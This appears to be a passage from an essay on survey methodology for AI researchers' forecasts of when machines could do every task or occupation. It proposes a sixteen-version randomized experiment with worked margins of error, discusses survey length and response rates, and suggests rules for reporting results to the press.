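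*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a review of 13 studies from 2014 to 2024 that used Delphi to examine the future of AI. It lists long schedules and experts dropping out among the method's traditional limitations. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, adds that suitable experts are scarce and the procedures are expensive. Some participants wanted to find out whether language models could stand in for experts, while others worried that nobody had shown this to work. A survey about what AI researchers believe would still need to question the researchers themselves.

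Dividing ESPAI's 2,778 respondents into groups of eight would require about 347 meetings. It would be more realistic to invite 80 randomly chosen respondents to ten meetings of eight after the main survey and report their first and second estimates separately.

### An experiment with sixteen versions

None of these remedies would show how much each difference between ESPAI's task and occupation questions contributes to the 69-year gap. A survey would have to vary the differences independently to show that. The design below is a new proposal, although *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* also varied four features of a forecasting form at random.

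| Feature | Half of the respondents get | The other half get |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | "every task that people are now paid to do" | "every occupation that people now have" |
| Preamble | "Assume that scientific research continues without major disruption." | No preamble |
| Occupation items (four jobs and one of the last occupations) | Before the main question | After the main question |
| Answer format | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years |

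Everyone answers the same number of questions, so the length of the survey doesn't differ between versions. Here are two of the sixteen main questions:

> Assume that scientific research continues without major disruption. How many years will it be until there is a 10% chance that machines could do every occupation that people now have, better and more cheaply than people can? How many years will it be until there is a 50% chance, and until there is a 90% chance? Count what machines could do, even if nobody uses them for it.

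> How likely is it that within 10 years machines could do every task that people are now paid to do, better and more cheaply than people can? How likely is it within 20 years, and within 40? Count what machines could do, even if nobody uses them for it.

Four features with two settings each make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions. If all 2,778 respondents from 2023 took part, about 174 would see each version, but every comparison of a single feature would still use the whole sample. To measure the effect of "task" versus "occupation", analysts would compare the roughly 1,389 people who saw one of the eight "task" versions with the roughly 1,389 who saw one of the eight "occupation" versions. The other three features are balanced between the two groups, so they don't distort the comparison.

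The precision depends on how much the answers vary. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, probabilities from 269 AI researchers had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points on one fixed-date question. ESPAI's answers for all tasks within 20 years varied more. If they followed a bell curve, the published percentiles would imply about 34 points. Taking 30 as a round figure between the two, the standard error of a difference is

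30 × √(1/1,389 + 1/1,389) ≈ 1.14 points,

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 2.2 points either way.

| Comparison | People | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one feature | 1,389 against 1,389 | ±2.2 points |
| Whether one feature changes the effect of another | Four groups of about 694 | ±4.5 points |
| One version against one other | 174 against 174 | ±6.3 points |

In 2023, experts' average estimate of the chance within 20 years was about 22 percentage points higher for tasks than for occupations. The experiment would almost certainly detect the preamble's effect if it accounted for a quarter of this gap. It would probably miss an effect as small as a twentieth of the gap, but an effect that small would hardly matter.

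Analysts can combine the two formats by using the share of respondents who see at least a 50% chance within 20 years, which they can read directly from either format. This is simpler than using the averages above, which require fitted curves for people who answered in years. With this measure, the margin for a single feature would be at most 3.7 points.

The second row of the table matters because features can interact. The two invented sets of results below each show the average chance within 20 years.

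| | Result 1, jobs dated afterwards | Result 1, jobs dated first | Result 2, jobs dated afterwards | Result 2, jobs dated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 34% | 22% | 34% | 34% |
| Every occupation | 25% | 13% | 34% | 12% |

In result 1, the word "occupation" lowers the forecast by 9 points and dating the jobs first lowers it by 12, regardless of the other feature. In result 2, "task" and "occupation" give identical forecasts unless people have just dated the jobs. Someone who looked only at the overall effects would report 11 points for each feature and miss this interaction. The experiment would detect it easily, because dating the jobs first lowers the forecast by 22 points with one wording and not at all with the other, and the margin for that difference is 4.5 points.

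The design would make comparisons with earlier years less precise. Only two of the sixteen versions, with about 347 people between them, match the present task question's combination of features. Even if the team kept ESPAI's exact words, the margin on the average used for these comparisons would grow from 1.4 points to 3.2. Some people will also skip the main question. With 2,488 usable answers, as the two questions had in 2023, the margin for one feature would widen slightly, to 2.4 points. There are also 15 effects to test, counting every combination of features. Even if none were real, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%, if the tests were independent. The team should therefore announce in advance which effects it cares about.

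Respondents could also answer the other main question at the end. If the answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.5, comparing each person's two answers would cut the margin for tasks versus occupations to about 1.1 points. Researchers could still compare only the first answers, which respondents would give without any pressure to be consistent.

### Longer surveys and unsettled opinions

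Most of these remedies add questions, and longer surveys get fewer responses. ESPAI takes about 16 minutes and had a response rate of 15% in 2023. Karger and colleagues' survey took 8 hours on average, and only 3% of the experts they contacted (147 of 4,866) finished it, even though they paid $100 an hour. The two surveys sampled different populations, so length may not explain the whole gap in response rates. At $100 an hour, an eight-hour ESPAI with 2,778 respondents would cost about $2.2 million, compared with about $140,000 at $50 per respondent.

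Which experts complete a survey matters more than how many do. Of the economists on Karger and colleagues' invitation list, 57% had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 26% of those in the final sample. The team gave more weight to the underrepresented groups, which lowered the economists' forecast of labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress from 58% to 55%. The coherence checks moved the same forecast by only half a percentage point. A longer survey that removes inconsistencies but drives away senior researchers could therefore do more harm than good.

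ESPAI could use its existing system of random assignment to avoid this problem. Everyone could answer one version of the main question early on, and small random groups could then get the second date, the graph or the comprehension question. Each person's survey would be only a few minutes longer, and anyone who left during the extra part would already have answered the main question.

Many researchers may have no settled opinion for a survey to recover, and better wording can't fix that. The college graduates who put the risk of extinction at 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another probably had no firm estimate in mind. A survey can still find out how common this is. In 2023, 7.6% of those surveyed had thought "a great deal" about when machines would reach human level. In a sample of 2,778, that would be about 211 people, enough to measure the effect of one feature of a question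 to within about 8 points. If the 22-point gap between tasks and occupations disappeared among them, unformed opinions would be a likely cause, but if it remained, the questions themselves would be the more likely one.

Asking the same people the same question a month later would be another test. Someone who answers 20 years in October and 60 in November, with no important news in between, doesn't have a firm forecast, however the question is worded. Researchers should also offer "I don't have a view" as an answer and publish how many people choose it. Some will choose it just to finish sooner, but that may be better than collecting numbers they made up on the spot.

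### A headline sentence for the press

Even a perfect questionnaire can't prevent people from misquoting the results. The abstract that Grace and colleagues published in 2025 already covers most of what readers need, but not how widely the answers varied. A stricter set of rules, proposed here, would be:

- Describe the event as respondents saw it, including "could" if the question was about feasibility.
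- Put a probability beside every date.
- Keep any condition in the same sentence as the date.
- Include the spread of individual answers, not just the margin of error for the average.
- If another wording gave a very different date, report it in the next sentence.

For the 2023 ESPAI, the result might read:

> AI researchers see on average a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, if science continues without major disruption. The middle 70% of their answers for 2043 ranged from 4% to 75%. For every occupation rather than every task, and without that assumption about science, the average doesn't reach 50% until 2116.

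Under the rule about conditions, the Forecasting Research Institute's heading on LEAP's AGI results would also have had to say that its date of 2050 assumes AGI will arrive this century. A pooled date such as Adamczewski's 2073 should also appear only with the two dates it combines.

The team should put the full sentence at the top of its press release, since reporters copied the condition about science in 2024 when the abstract included it. The release should also include a version short enough for a headline, such as "Even odds that AI could do every task by 2047, researchers estimate". This version leaves out the condition and the spread but keeps the probability and the word "could". To test this approach, the team could send the new release to a random half of its press contacts and an ordinary one to the rest, then count how many stories in each group mention the 50% chance.
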